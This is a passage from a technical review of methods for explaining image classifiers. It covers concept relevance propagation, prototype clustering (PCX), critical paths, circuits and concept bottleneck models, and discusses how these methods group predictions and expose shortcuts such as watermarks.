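where $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is the ordinary LRP rule.

In the two-unit network from the explanation of LRP, unit 1 had a relevance of 4 and unit 2 a relevance of 2. Sending relevance back through unit 1 alone gives 2 to each pixel. Sending it through unit 2 alone gives 0.5 to pixel A and 1.5 to pixel B. The two maps add up to the ordinary heat map, and each map sums to its unit's contribution to the class score.

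These maps show where a channel's evidence is in the image, but not what it is. Achtibat and colleagues therefore illustrate each channel with the images on which it had the highest relevance, cropped to the relevant part. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heat map mostly marked the head. CRP identified separate channels for red spots, black eyes and dotted textures, and the dots on the bird's body contributed most.

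A channel can respond strongly to something that doesn't help the prediction, so the older practice of illustrating a channel with the images that activate it most doesn't show how the network uses it. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in a VGG-16 network that all responded to buttons. In a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. In a picture of a laptop, it was almost the reverse. Comparing activations would make these channels look interchangeable, although the network uses them to tell the two classes apart.

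CRP also helped people detect a shortcut. Participants in groups of 25 judged whether a black border had influenced a network's predictions. With CRP, they were right 89.1% of the time when it had and 72.6% when it hadn't. The figures for Grad-CAM, the next best method, were 74.9% and 52.6%. However, participants rated the CRP explanations the least clear.

### From relevance to strategies

CRP explains one prediction at a time. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which uses the same relevances to find groups of predictions.

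For each image, PCX sums the relevance within each channel of one layer, then divides each sum by the total of the sums' absolute values. This gives a vector $\nu$ of shares. Two images with channel relevances of $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ both have the vector $(0.67, 0.33)$, because their predictions differ in strength but use the units in the same proportions.

PCX then takes the training images of one class and fits a Gaussian mixture to their vectors. This model treats the vectors as coming from several bell-shaped clouds:

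$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

For class $k$, component $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i^k$, a mean $\mu_i^k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$. The covariance matrix describes how much each unit's share varies and which shares vary together. Dreyer and colleagues interpret each component as a prediction strategy and call it a prototype. Since the mean usually doesn't match any real image, they show the training images closest to it.

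A new image goes to the component under which its vector has the highest probability density:

$$\rho^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{k,i}\, \log p_i^k(\nu).$$

Here $p_i^k$ is the density of a single component. If the density under the whole class mixture is low, the prediction is unusual for its class. The difference

$$\Delta_i^k = \nu - \mu_i^k$$

shows why. Positive entries belong to units that the network used more than is typical for the strategy, and negative entries to units it used less. In one photograph of a flamingo, the network relied more than usual on water and less than usual on the colour red.

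PCX takes a class as input and finds the groups within it. As with SpRAy, the classes come from the dataset's labels, but predicted classes would also work.

### A worked assignment

Suppose two channels, one for sails and one for bows, account for all the differences among a network's ship predictions. The rest of the relevance goes to other channels in fixed amounts. PCX has found two components:

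- The sail component has a mean of $(0.6, 0.1)$ and a standard deviation of 0.05 for each unit.
- The bow component has a mean of $(0.2, 0.5)$ and a standard deviation of 0.2 for each unit.

The two shares vary independently within each component. Two new images then give these results:

| | Sail share | Bow share | Density, sail component | Density, bow component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 23.4 | 0.19 |
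| Image 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Image 1 goes to the sail component. Its differences from the mean are $-0.05$ for the sail and $+0.05$ for the bow, so it is typical.

Image 2 is assigned to the bow component, even though the sail contributed more than twice as much as the bow and the image's vector is closer to the sail mean (a distance of 0.18) than to the bow mean (0.39). This happens because the sail images are so similar to one another that 0.18 is very far for them, while the bow images vary widely. Compared with the bow mean, the image's vector is 0.25 higher for the sail and 0.30 lower for the bow. Listing these differences keeps readers from concluding from the assignment alone that the network recognised this ship by its bow.

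### Relevance compared with activation

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks trained on ImageNet. They also ran it with activations in place of relevances, which shows whether it matters that a unit contributes to the prediction or only that it responds. They used five measures:

- Faithfulness is how far the class score falls when they switch off the units that matter most to the nearest prototype.
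- Stability is how similar the prototypes are when they come from different subsets of the data.
- Sparseness is how far a prototype concentrates on a few units.
- Coverage is how accurately PCX assigns new images to eight related animal classes, which stand in for known strategies. (Elsewhere, coverage means the share of images to which an explanation applies.)
- Outlier detection is how well PCX recognises images from other classes of the same animal family, where 50 is the score for guessing.

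The figures are averages over the networks' layers, in the order VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Higher is better.

| Measure | Relevance (LRP) | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
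| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Relevance did much better than activation on coverage, where guessing would score 12.5. It was only slightly better on faithfulness, and activation gave more stable prototypes for two of the three networks.

The coverage result is weaker evidence about strategies than it may appear, because telling Persian cats from Siamese cats is a different task from finding two ways a network recognises Persian cats. LRP also starts from the score of one chosen class, whereas activations are the same whichever class is chosen. Some of the gap may therefore come from class information that LRP puts into the vector at the start.

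The choice of LRP rule also affects the results. A composite of several rules, which is less sensitive to noisy gradients, raised stability on VGG-16 from 91.7 to 98.1 but lowered coverage from 56.4 to 42.3. The Gaussian mixture helped less. Plain k-means clustering, which ignores covariance, had a coverage of 55.7 on VGG-16 and 66.9 on EfficientNet-B0.

Using more prototypes per class improved coverage, sparseness and outlier detection but lowered stability. It had no significant effect on faithfulness.

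### Watermarks and cats in cartons

When PCX used a single prototype for the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic unit responded to the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had already found with SpRAy. Both methods use LRP, so they are not fully independent. SpRAy identifies clusters that stand apart from the rest of the class, but a shortcut that the network uses for most images in a class might not form such a cluster. It would still appear in the mean of the PCX prototype.

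Dreyer and colleagues also looked at carton images that were far from the prototype. One cluster showed cats sitting in boxes. Units that respond to cats had contributed to the carton score, and the network gave these images a high probability of being cartons. The relevance of the cat units is the evidence for the shortcut. The high probability alone is weak evidence, because the pictures do contain cartons. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes to eight, the cat images got their own prototype.

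Other classes had similar groups. The network relied on fences to recognize some white wolves and on dogs to recognize some tennis balls. Some prototypes revealed mistakes in the dataset, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages. For "hen", the prototypes separated brown, white and black birds, which raises no concern about shortcuts.

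### Sets of units that are active together

PCX compares the shares of all the units in a layer. *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) instead uses pattern mining to find small sets of units that often occur together. Shops use the same technique to find products that customers often buy together.

They first use Grad-CAM to choose the most important patches of each image. For each patch, they list the filters in the last convolutional layer that respond most strongly, along with the predicted class. In their illustration, three patches from pictures of huskies give these lists:

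- 92, 100, 274, 288, 300
- 50, 60, 92, 274, 288
- 92, 274, 280, 288, 500

Filters 92, 274 and 288 appear in all three. The algorithm looks for sets of filters that occur in more than half of a class's patches and turns them into rules, such as "filters 92, 274 and 288 indicate a husky". The patches that contain a set form a group, so the method finds the groups itself. A group can include images from several classes.

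To check that the filters matter, Meynen and colleagues set the ones selected for each class to zero. Zeroing about ten filters per class reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 71.59% to 45.67%, while zeroing ten random filters left it at 71.39%. Zeroing the selected filters in ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy from 76.13% to 68.63%. An earlier method reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 50.53% with only about half as many filters. These tests show that the filters matter to the class as a whole, but not that the images in a group depend on their shared filters more than other images of the class do.

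Two other methods find groups from activations alone. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2020) clusters images and neurons together without labels. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) clusters images by how they activate one layer, after removing information about location. Neither measures how much a unit contributed to the prediction, so either could group a remote control with a laptop because both activate the button channels.

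### Routes through the network

The methods above usually examine one layer at a time, but a network could use the same units for two images in one layer and different units in the next. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) compares images by the channels throughout the network that are needed to classify them.

Their method multiplies every channel by an adjustable number called a gate. For a single image $x$, it looks for gates $\Lambda$ that solve

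$$\min_{\Lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k \|\lambda_k\|_1,$$

where $f(x)$ is the original output, $f(x;\Lambda)$ is the output with the gates in place, and $\lambda_k$ contains the gates of layer $k$. The first term keeps the two outputs similar. The second pushes gates towards zero, which switches channels off. The method makes 30 adjustments to the gates for each image and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The channels that stay on form the image's critical path.

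On VGG-16, the critical paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. When Wang and colleagues switched off the most important 1% of each path, the network's accuracy dropped by 33.84%.

They then clustered the gates of images from the same class. For tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster showed the fish from the side, another showed anglers holding it, and a third contained difficult pictures, including a rotated one. Like PCX, the method is given the class and finds groups within it. In a comparison over 100 classes, these clusters were rated more consistent in appearance than clusters of activations in 52% of judgements, less consistent in 22% and no different in 26%. But images that look alike need not share a logic, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the clusters are correct.

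Selecting units by their contributions avoids the search for gates. *NPC* (2022) defines an image's critical path as the units with the highest relevance in each layer. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that paths selected by contribution are locally linear in ReLU networks. This connects them to OpenBox's polytopes, because a network is also linear inside each polytope.

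A simpler way to define a route is to cluster the images separately at several layers. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) records which cluster an image belongs to at each layer, following *PathFinder*, a similar method from 2022. An image in cluster 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2–5–1, and all images with that path form a group. This method finds groups without being given a class.

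They tested it on a network trained to tell cats from dogs, using pictures in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. When they randomised the patch colours, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, so the network was relying on the patches. Three paths accounted for nearly all of 10,000 images. One had 4,578 images, all but two with a blue patch. Another had 4,572, nearly all with a red patch. The third had 847 images with mixed patch colours, about half of them cats.

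This is a good result, but the shortcut was very strong and the task had only two classes. The method produces many more groups on ImageNet. Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied it to four layers of a vision transformer and found 28,712 different paths, of which the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. Small changes to an image can also move it to another group. In a network that classifies hair colour, the largest combination of rotation, shifting and scaling changed more than a fifth of the cluster assignments, while accuracy stayed above 90%.

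### Circuits usually start from a given group

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's units or connections that is enough to produce some behaviour. A circuit is more detailed than a list of important units because it shows how one unit affects the next. But most methods for finding circuits in vision models start with a group of images and look for its circuit, so they solve only half of the problem.

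*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from the units that one image activates unusually strongly. It switches off each unit and finds which units in the next layer respond less. It keeps a connection between two units if the effect is large and they also tend to respond to the same images. Repeating this layer by layer gives several circuits per image. A picture of a scoreboard had 17, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

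Switching off the units in these circuits reduced ResNet-50's average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while switching off the same number of other units reduced it only to 16.12. The method can also find circuits that several images share, such as one for wheels in pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, but the user has to supply the images. A shared circuit may have little to do with the label, because the search starts from what the image activates rather than from the class score.

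In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) find a single circuit in a vision transformer for a whole class. For each image, they use software to make a copy with the object replaced by plausible background. They then go through the transformer's connections one by one, replacing the signal from the original image with the signal from the copy. If the class score barely changes, they leave the connection out of the circuit.

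The circuit can depend heavily on which images the researcher chose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a circuit-finding method many times, each time on a random part of the image set. They keep the units that almost every run includes, and leave out those on which the runs disagree. With high confidence, these decisions stay the same after up to

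$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of images. Here $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of dropping an image from a run, and $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree. If each run drops 90% of the images on average and 95% of runs must agree, the guarantee covers five changes. For African crocodiles, the method kept units for teeth and dropped a unit for birds. On images unlike those used to find the circuits, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones.

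A stable circuit can still mix several strategies. If a network recognises some ships by their sails and others by their bows, a circuit for "ship" may contain the units for both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in language models, which can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. It clusters the examples by how much each part of the model contributed, much as PCX does, and it also assumes that the contribution scores reflect what the model does.

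### Choosing components and interpreting units

The analyst sets the number of components, so PCX doesn't determine how many strategies a class has. With one component, the prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water. With four, PCX separated boats that were spraying from those that weren't. Neither number is obviously correct, and the cats in cartons show that a small number can hide a group that matters.

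More components make the covariance matrices harder to estimate, and Dreyer and colleagues note that the estimates become unstable with few images. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, or roughly 160 per component if eight components share them equally. With fewer images than channels, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the density formula needs a correction. This is worse for rare shortcuts, because they affect few images.

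The meaning of a shared unit can also be unclear. Achtibat and colleagues found a filter in VGG-16 that responded to watermarks in several classes, including "safe" and "screw". The network also used it to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. The filter seems to respond to thin pale lines, whatever they belong to. Similarly, Meynen and colleagues found a group of filters that connected pictures of fish with pictures of ambulances.

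This can affect groups within a single class. One unit that mattered for cartons responds to thin lines like those in a spider's web, and Dreyer and colleagues think that both the printing on a box and the watermark probably activate it. The printing is a reasonable clue to a carton, while the watermark is a shortcut. If both activate the same unit, two images can have similar relevance vectors for different reasons.

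PCX could replace single units with other directions in the network's internal representation, such as the concepts from a sparse autoencoder. These might separate the printing from the watermark, but the groups would then depend on a learned dictionary again.

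## Why single-image explanation, labelled concepts and redesigned models drew more work

Most of the methods described so far appeared in 2019 or later. When Lam and colleagues published theirs in 2021, they called the unsupervised search for a common decision logic a novel problem that nobody had studied systematically. The only paper they cite for this claim is the 2019 one that introduced ACE, a method that itself explains whole classes of images. SpRAy, also from 2019, had already grouped predictions by their heat maps, but Lam and colleagues' review of earlier work has no category for such methods.

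### How new the problem was

ACE and TCAV analyse images one at a time and then combine the results. *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) instead learns one explanation from all the images of a class together. It calls explanations of whole classes "imperative but under-explored".

Their method looks for a single faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the network abandon the label $y$ when they subtract it from any image of that class. They find it by minimising

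$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Z_y(x_i-\delta) + Z_y\big(t(x_i-\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_1,$$

where $Z_y$ is the score for class $y$ before softmax and $t$ adds slight noise and a small rotation. The last term keeps the pattern small. They then measure how far the pattern lowers each unit's activation, on average, and treat the units that fall most as the most important for the class. Finally, they add up the channels in proportion to their importance and test how well the result separates images of a labelled concept, such as banded texture, from other images.

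For 100 ImageNet classes, these patterns reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 87.7% to 9.7%. Wu and colleagues also pasted each class's five most important concepts onto a blank image, which recovered more than 74% of the original accuracy in all three networks they tested. The method also revealed biases in ResNet-50, which associated aprons with women and ping-pong balls with Asian people.

However, Wu and colleagues treat the class as one group. They look for concepts that are often important for the class and accept that unusual images get less attention. If a network recognises a class in several ways, a single pattern has to suppress them all, and the explanation mixes them.

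Lam and colleagues' claim is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Researchers had already explained whole classes and used SpRAy to find groups of images within them. Lam and colleagues' method was new because it started from one image and searched for its group and the group's shared logic together.

### How the work is distributed

Wan and colleagues sort methods for explaining visual recognition by what they explain. The table counts the different works they cite under each heading.

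| Category | What the explanation covers | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One image, or its patches or features | 28 |
| Semi-local | Images that share a category or concept, or show the same individual | 36 |
| Global | The whole model or its neurons | 14 |

Ten works appear under both "local" and "semi-local". Wan and colleagues chose representative methods rather than every paper, so these numbers only roughly indicate how much work exists. Still, they don't support the common impression that nearly all research concerns single images.

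The neglected part of the problem is finding out which images belong together. Most semi-local methods start from a category or concept that people have already defined. Wan and colleagues describe only two methods under "clustering", SpRAy and ECLAD, and ECLAD clusters activations into concepts rather than sorting images into groups. They cite eight under the heading for explanations by prototype or example.

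### The case for explaining one decision

When a network labels a patient's X-ray "pneumonia", the patient mainly wants to know why their own X-ray got that label. A summary of how the network treats most X-rays may not apply to theirs.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. They can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, with one category excluded. Annex III includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement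 and migration, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A network that reads X-rays would probably count as a medical device, which comes under a different annex, so the patient might not have this right.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, left its general application date at 2 August 2026, and Article 86 applies from that date. But the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so people may find the right in Article 86 hard to use before then.

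Grad-CAM dates from 2016 and the EU AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so the Act can't explain why single-image methods became popular. Legal concerns may still have had some influence, because researchers were already discussing a right to explanation under earlier EU rules by 2016. Article 86 of the Act doesn't require a heat map. If a system rejects an applicant because of a shortcut it uses for hundreds of people, that shortcut is arguably one of the main elements of the decision.

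Heat maps are also quick to compute, and anyone can look at them straight away. Wan and colleagues measured an average of 108 milliseconds per Grad-CAM map, so 10,000 maps would take 18 minutes.

Making the maps takes little computation, but a person who spent ten seconds looking at each of those 10,000 maps would need nearly 28 hours, and would then have to remember which ones were alike. Lam and colleagues add that an explanation of one image is sensitive to noise in that image, so it may not apply to other images.

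Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a single map can also be ambiguous. If it highlights a husky's fur, that may explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but not why it chose a dog over a cat. They argue that people often want to know why the network chose one class over another, or which features it uses to recognise a broader category such as "dog", and that most methods can't answer these questions.

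Understanding even one decision may require looking at many similar images. Suppose the heat map for a patient's X-ray highlights a corner. On its own, this could be an error in the map. But if the heat maps for 300 other X-rays that the network labelled "pneumonia" highlight the same corner, and that corner contains the hospital's marker, a much better explanation is that the network uses the marker as a shortcut.

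### The case for labelled concepts

TCAV and Net2Vec, both from 2018, begin with concepts that people have chosen and labelled. For TCAV, a researcher might collect images with stripes and images without. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer, which gives a direction in those activations for "stripes". TCAV then scores this direction for a class such as "zebra", in the same way that ACE scores its clusters. Net2Vec studies how combinations of filters encode a labelled concept, because a single filter rarely corresponds to a single concept.

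The main advantage of labelled concepts is that the researcher knows what each one is supposed to mean and can test it. New images with and without stripes will show whether the direction detects stripes. An extracted concept can't be tested this way until somebody decides what it represents. Labelled concepts are also useful for checking a specific suspicion. A hospital worried about its marker can collect X-rays with and without it and measure the effect directly, instead of relying on a clustering algorithm to separate them.

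The usual objection to labelled concepts is the cost of the labels, which is still a problem. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) describes them as costly because experts have to supply them. The method also can't find a shortcut that isn't on the list of labelled concepts, such as the aeroplane padding.

Wu and colleagues object to how TCAV is calculated. It uses gradients, which describe the network only in a small neighbourhood of each image, and it processes each image separately before averaging. In one test, they trained small classifiers to recognise a class from the units that each method identified as important. For ResNet-50, the classifiers were right 95.9% of the time with Wu and colleagues' units and 89.0% with those from TCAV's averaged gradients. Wu and colleagues' units therefore carry more information about the class, although the network might not use all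 of it.

One could also group images by how strongly their predictions depend on each labelled concept. This would be useful if the list of concepts were good, but two images whose predictions depend on different unlisted features could end up in the same group.

### The case for building the explanation in

Other researchers change the network so that it has to use something people can understand. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical image parts learned during training, and adds up the matches to reach a class. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has a red beak", and then predicts the class from that list alone:

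$$c = h(g(x)), \qquad \hat{y} = f(c).$$

Here $g$ extracts features from the image $x$, $h$ turns them into concept values $c$, and $f$ is usually a simple function, such as a weighted sum.

This alternative has an advantage over the other two because it can make finding a group trivial. In a "hard" bottleneck, every concept value is 0 or 1. Two images with the same list of values go through the same calculation from that point on, so they always get the same label. A group can be found by collecting the images with identical lists, without clustering heat maps or choosing boundaries, and the logic is already expressed in named concepts.

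Alshami and colleagues tested whether such models achieve this in practice. They compared three hard bottlenecks with three "soft" ones, which pass on more finely graded values. All six used ResNet-50 to extract features. The figures show how often each type predicted the correct class, with an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks |
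|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |

The bottleneck barely reduces accuracy on the bird photographs, but the hard models fail almost completely on PartImageNet, even though they get at least 98% of the concepts right. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and Alshami and colleagues found that even perfect knowledge of which concepts were present would give only about 12% accuracy.

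The soft models reach 71% to 75% accuracy with the same 40 concepts. Most of that accuracy must come from leakage, which is information in the graded values that the concept names don't describe. For example, a value of 0.83 for "head" might give the last layer information about the kind of head. Two images could then have the same named parts but get their labels for different reasons, which brings back the original problem.

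The names can also be misleading. Alshami and colleagues tested models on bird images edited to replace one feature with another. The models detected the new feature in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, although most had been about 95% accurate on ordinary images. They had probably learned which features usually go with each species, so a model could report "red beak" because it had recognised the species, without using the beak as evidence.

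Heat maps for the individual concepts support the same conclusion. With Grad-CAM, only 26% to 40% of the highlighted evidence for a bird concept fell on the right part of the bird, and the figure for Pascal-Part was 6% to 7%. Some of this may be because the heat maps are coarse compared with small parts. Guided Grad-CAM, a finer method, gave 53% to 68% for the birds, but still no more than 10% for Pascal-Part.

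ProtoPNet shows which patch matched which prototype, but not whether the match came from colour, texture or shape. Wan and colleagues describe a later method that changes these properties one by one to find out.

A redesigned network's explanations also cover only its own predictions, not the old classifier's, which doctors may already have acted on. The new network may be slower too. In Wan and colleagues' tests, six types of concept bottleneck took 1% to 73% longer to run than an ordinary network.

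### A middle course: part names from a few labelled images

One way to get named explanations for an existing network is to label a small number of images and transfer the labels to the rest. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) do this with object parts in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*. They labelled parts in 15% of the images of each class, or roughly 1,800 bird photographs and 2,400 car photographs.

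For each unlabelled image, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small segments.
2. Find the labelled image that looks most similar.
3. Match each segment to a place in the labelled image, using activations from several layers, and copy the part name from there.
4. Search for minimal sets of segments that keep the class score above 90% of its original value when everything else in the image is blurred.
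5. Replace the segments in each set with their part names, giving a rule such as "head, wing and beak".

The fourth step usually finds several sets per image, since a network may be able to recognise a bird either from its head and wing or from its tail and chest. A greedy algorithm then selects rules for the whole class, each time picking the rule that covers the most images not yet covered.

Suppose a class has 100 ships. The sail alone is enough for the prediction on 50 of them, the wheelhouse alone on another 30, and the bow and mast together on 40, of which 25 are also in the sail group and 15 are in neither group. The algorithm picks the sail first, then the wheelhouse, then the bow and mast, and five ships remain unexplained. Because Rathore and Tadepalli count each image only under the first rule that covers it, the bow and mast get a share of 15%, though they are enough for 40% of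 the ships. The shares therefore describe the list of rules, not how many predictions depend on each part.

The copied labels were right for 84% of segments on average across the 158 PartImageNet classes. That is good enough to be useful, but if errors were independent, about 40% of three-part rules would contain at least one wrong name.

This method comes close to fitting the task because it works on an existing network and returns rules together with the images they cover. But it has the main limitation of labelled concepts. A source tag or a hospital's marker is not a bird part, so it would at best appear as "background". Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body". They left background out of these rules because they considered it uninformative, though it may be the most informative part for anyone looking for shortcuts.

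A full set of rules can be far too long to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) addresses this by storing explanations in a database that people can question in ordinary English. Its explanations are of a similar kind and list the objects that are sufficient for a VGG-19 network to recognise a scene. A user might ask what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model translates the question into a database query, and the system returns the percentage and example images.

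Vasu and Mangannavar trained the language model on 50,000 questions built from 24 templates. Its queries returned the right result for about 95% of new questions, compared with 74% for a system of fixed text patterns. Without this training, the language models they tried were right less than 5% of the time. The trained model still got about 90% right on a database with different objects and scenes. Spelling mistakes lowered its accuracy on the original database to 80%.

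These figures measure how well the system interprets questions, not whether the stored explanations are correct, and a fluent answer could make a poor explanation more convincing. The system can retrieve a group and its size, but only if the user already knows what to ask and the database contains a word for it.

### Why finding groups drew less work

The alternatives drew more work partly because researchers could get useful results from them without first solving the harder problem of which images belong together. Four features of the field may also have contributed. There is good evidence for most of them, but their effect on how much work people did is largely inferred.

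The most direct obstacle is the circular problem that Lam and colleagues identified, which doesn't arise when explaining one image or a labelled class. This probably discouraged researchers, though no survey confirms it.

There is also no correct answer to compare a discovered group with. Alshami and colleagues say that evaluation is harder without labelled concepts, and their two measures of whether a learned concept has a single meaning gave conflicting results. Two of the models scored among the worst on the first measure, which relies on descriptions from a language model. The second compares the images directly, and its results largely matched earlier studies in which people had judged these models favourably.

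The lack of correct answers can't be the whole explanation, because heat maps don't have them either and still became very popular. The difference may be that heat maps have convenient tests that don't need them. Researchers can hide the highlighted pixels and see whether the classifier's score falls, or check whether the highlighted area overlaps the object. Neither test shows whether two images belong in the same group.

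Existing software and benchmarks reflect this imbalance. Wan and colleagues observe that most toolkits focus on measuring whether an explanation marks the right part of an image, and suggest this is because heat maps dominated the field for so long. Elisha and colleagues report that existing measures deal almost entirely with the evidence for one class in one image. This probably made the imbalance worse, since ready-made tests exist for new heat-map methods but not for new grouping methods. But the causation is uncertain, and two of the toolkits that Wan and colleagues list, Captum and Xplique, also include concept-based methods.

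Finally, related work appears under many different names. Wu and colleagues call an explanation of one class "global", while Wan and colleagues call it "semi-local". Lam and colleagues use the term "representative" interpretations, and other researchers write about strategies, prototypes or paths. Elisha and colleagues use "group" to mean a broad category such as dogs. These differences may have slowed research down, though that is only a guess. They would at least make earlier work easy to miss. A reader who looked only at the semi-local methods in Wan and colleagues' survey would find TCAV, ProtoPNet and ACE, but not SpRAy, which the survey lists as local.

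## Does a shared decision region mean a shared reason?

The four accounts of common decision logic can group the same images differently. Lam and colleagues argue that all the images in a decision region share a logic, because the same boundaries give them the same class. Under the other three accounts, a network can use different evidence to classify different images in that region. The small ship network is a simple example.

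### Two kinds of evidence in one region

In the worked run, the method chose the single boundary $a+b=3$ and covered four ships. Lam and colleagues don't discuss a case like this, but the contributions follow from the network's formula. "Without $a$" means $a$ is set to zero.

| Image | Score from $a$ | Score from $b$ | Label without $a$ | Label without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0)$ | 3 | 0 | other | ship |
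| $(5,0)$ | 4 | 0 | other | ship |
| $(0,4)$ | 0 | 3 | ship | other |
| $(0,5)$ | 0 | 4 | ship | other |

The first two images depend entirely on $a$ and the last two entirely on $b$, so the largest region joins two reasons.

The boundary the images share, $a+b=3$, doesn't decide their labels. It is part of the network's decision boundary only between $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, where both units are on. If $a$ falls from 4 while $b$ stays at 0, the image leaves the region at $a=3$, but its label doesn't change until $a=2$.

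The four images arguably share one reason, which is that $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 3. This description is natural if $a$ responds to sails seen from the left and $b$ to sails seen from the right. But suppose the task is to detect pneumonia, and $a$ responds to a shadow on the lung while $b$ responds to the hospital's marker. The description is then a bad one, because the region groups patients with a visible shadow with patients whose X-rays have only the marker. The geometry is identical in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the description is appropriate.

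The heat maps might reveal the difference. The region gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight, so the maps would mark the shadow in some X-rays and the marker in others. But Lam and colleagues' case studies show only the input and its four most similar images, which is weak evidence that the highlighted feature stays the same across the region. Average Drop can't show whether it does either, because maps that mark the sail in one picture and the bow in another could preserve both scores.

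### A different sample, a different group

The line $a+b=3$ was available only because the sample included an image from the middle of the plane. Without that image, the method would have chosen $a=2$ and covered a smaller group, $(4,0)$ and $(5,0)$, in which both images rely on $a$. When both lines are available, the method selects $a+b=3$ because it leaves out no ships. Maximising coverage therefore favours merging images with different evidence whenever one boundary can enclose them.

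Chance can decide which group appears. There are 35 ways to sample three of the seven reference images, and working through them for the input $(4,0)$ gives these results:

| Boundaries in the sample | Number of samples | Images covered |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b=3$, with or without others | 25 | all four ships |
| $a=2$ but not $a+b=3$ | 9 | the two ships that rely on $a$ |
| only $b=2$ | 1 | all seven images |

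In the last case, the slack is 3, so the search stops before it chooses anything.

Lam and colleagues report that the number of sampled boundaries has little influence on performance, with stable results above about 50. But they measured performance by how accurately the regions predicted both the correct labels and the network's own output. In the small network, the four-ship region and the two-ship region both agree perfectly with the network on the images they cover. Two runs on a real network could likewise both reach 99% agreement and still group the images differently.

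Over their five repeated runs, the standard deviation of the Average Drop was at most 0.33 percentage points on any dataset, so the heat maps' average quality hardly varied. This also doesn't show that the same images were grouped together each time. Comparing the lists of covered images from different runs would test that.

### When the last part of the network is linear

The problem is more serious in networks such as ResNet, which have no hidden layer after the last convolutional layer. They average each channel over all $Z$ positions and compute every class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

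$$v_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}, \qquad s_c = \sum_k w_{ck}v_k + b_c.$$

Here $w_{ck}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Lam and colleagues tested only VGG-19, which has hidden ReLU layers at this point, but their definitions also cover networks without them.

With two classes, the scores are equal where

$$\sum_k (w_{1k}-w_{2k})\,v_k + (b_1-b_2) = 0.$$

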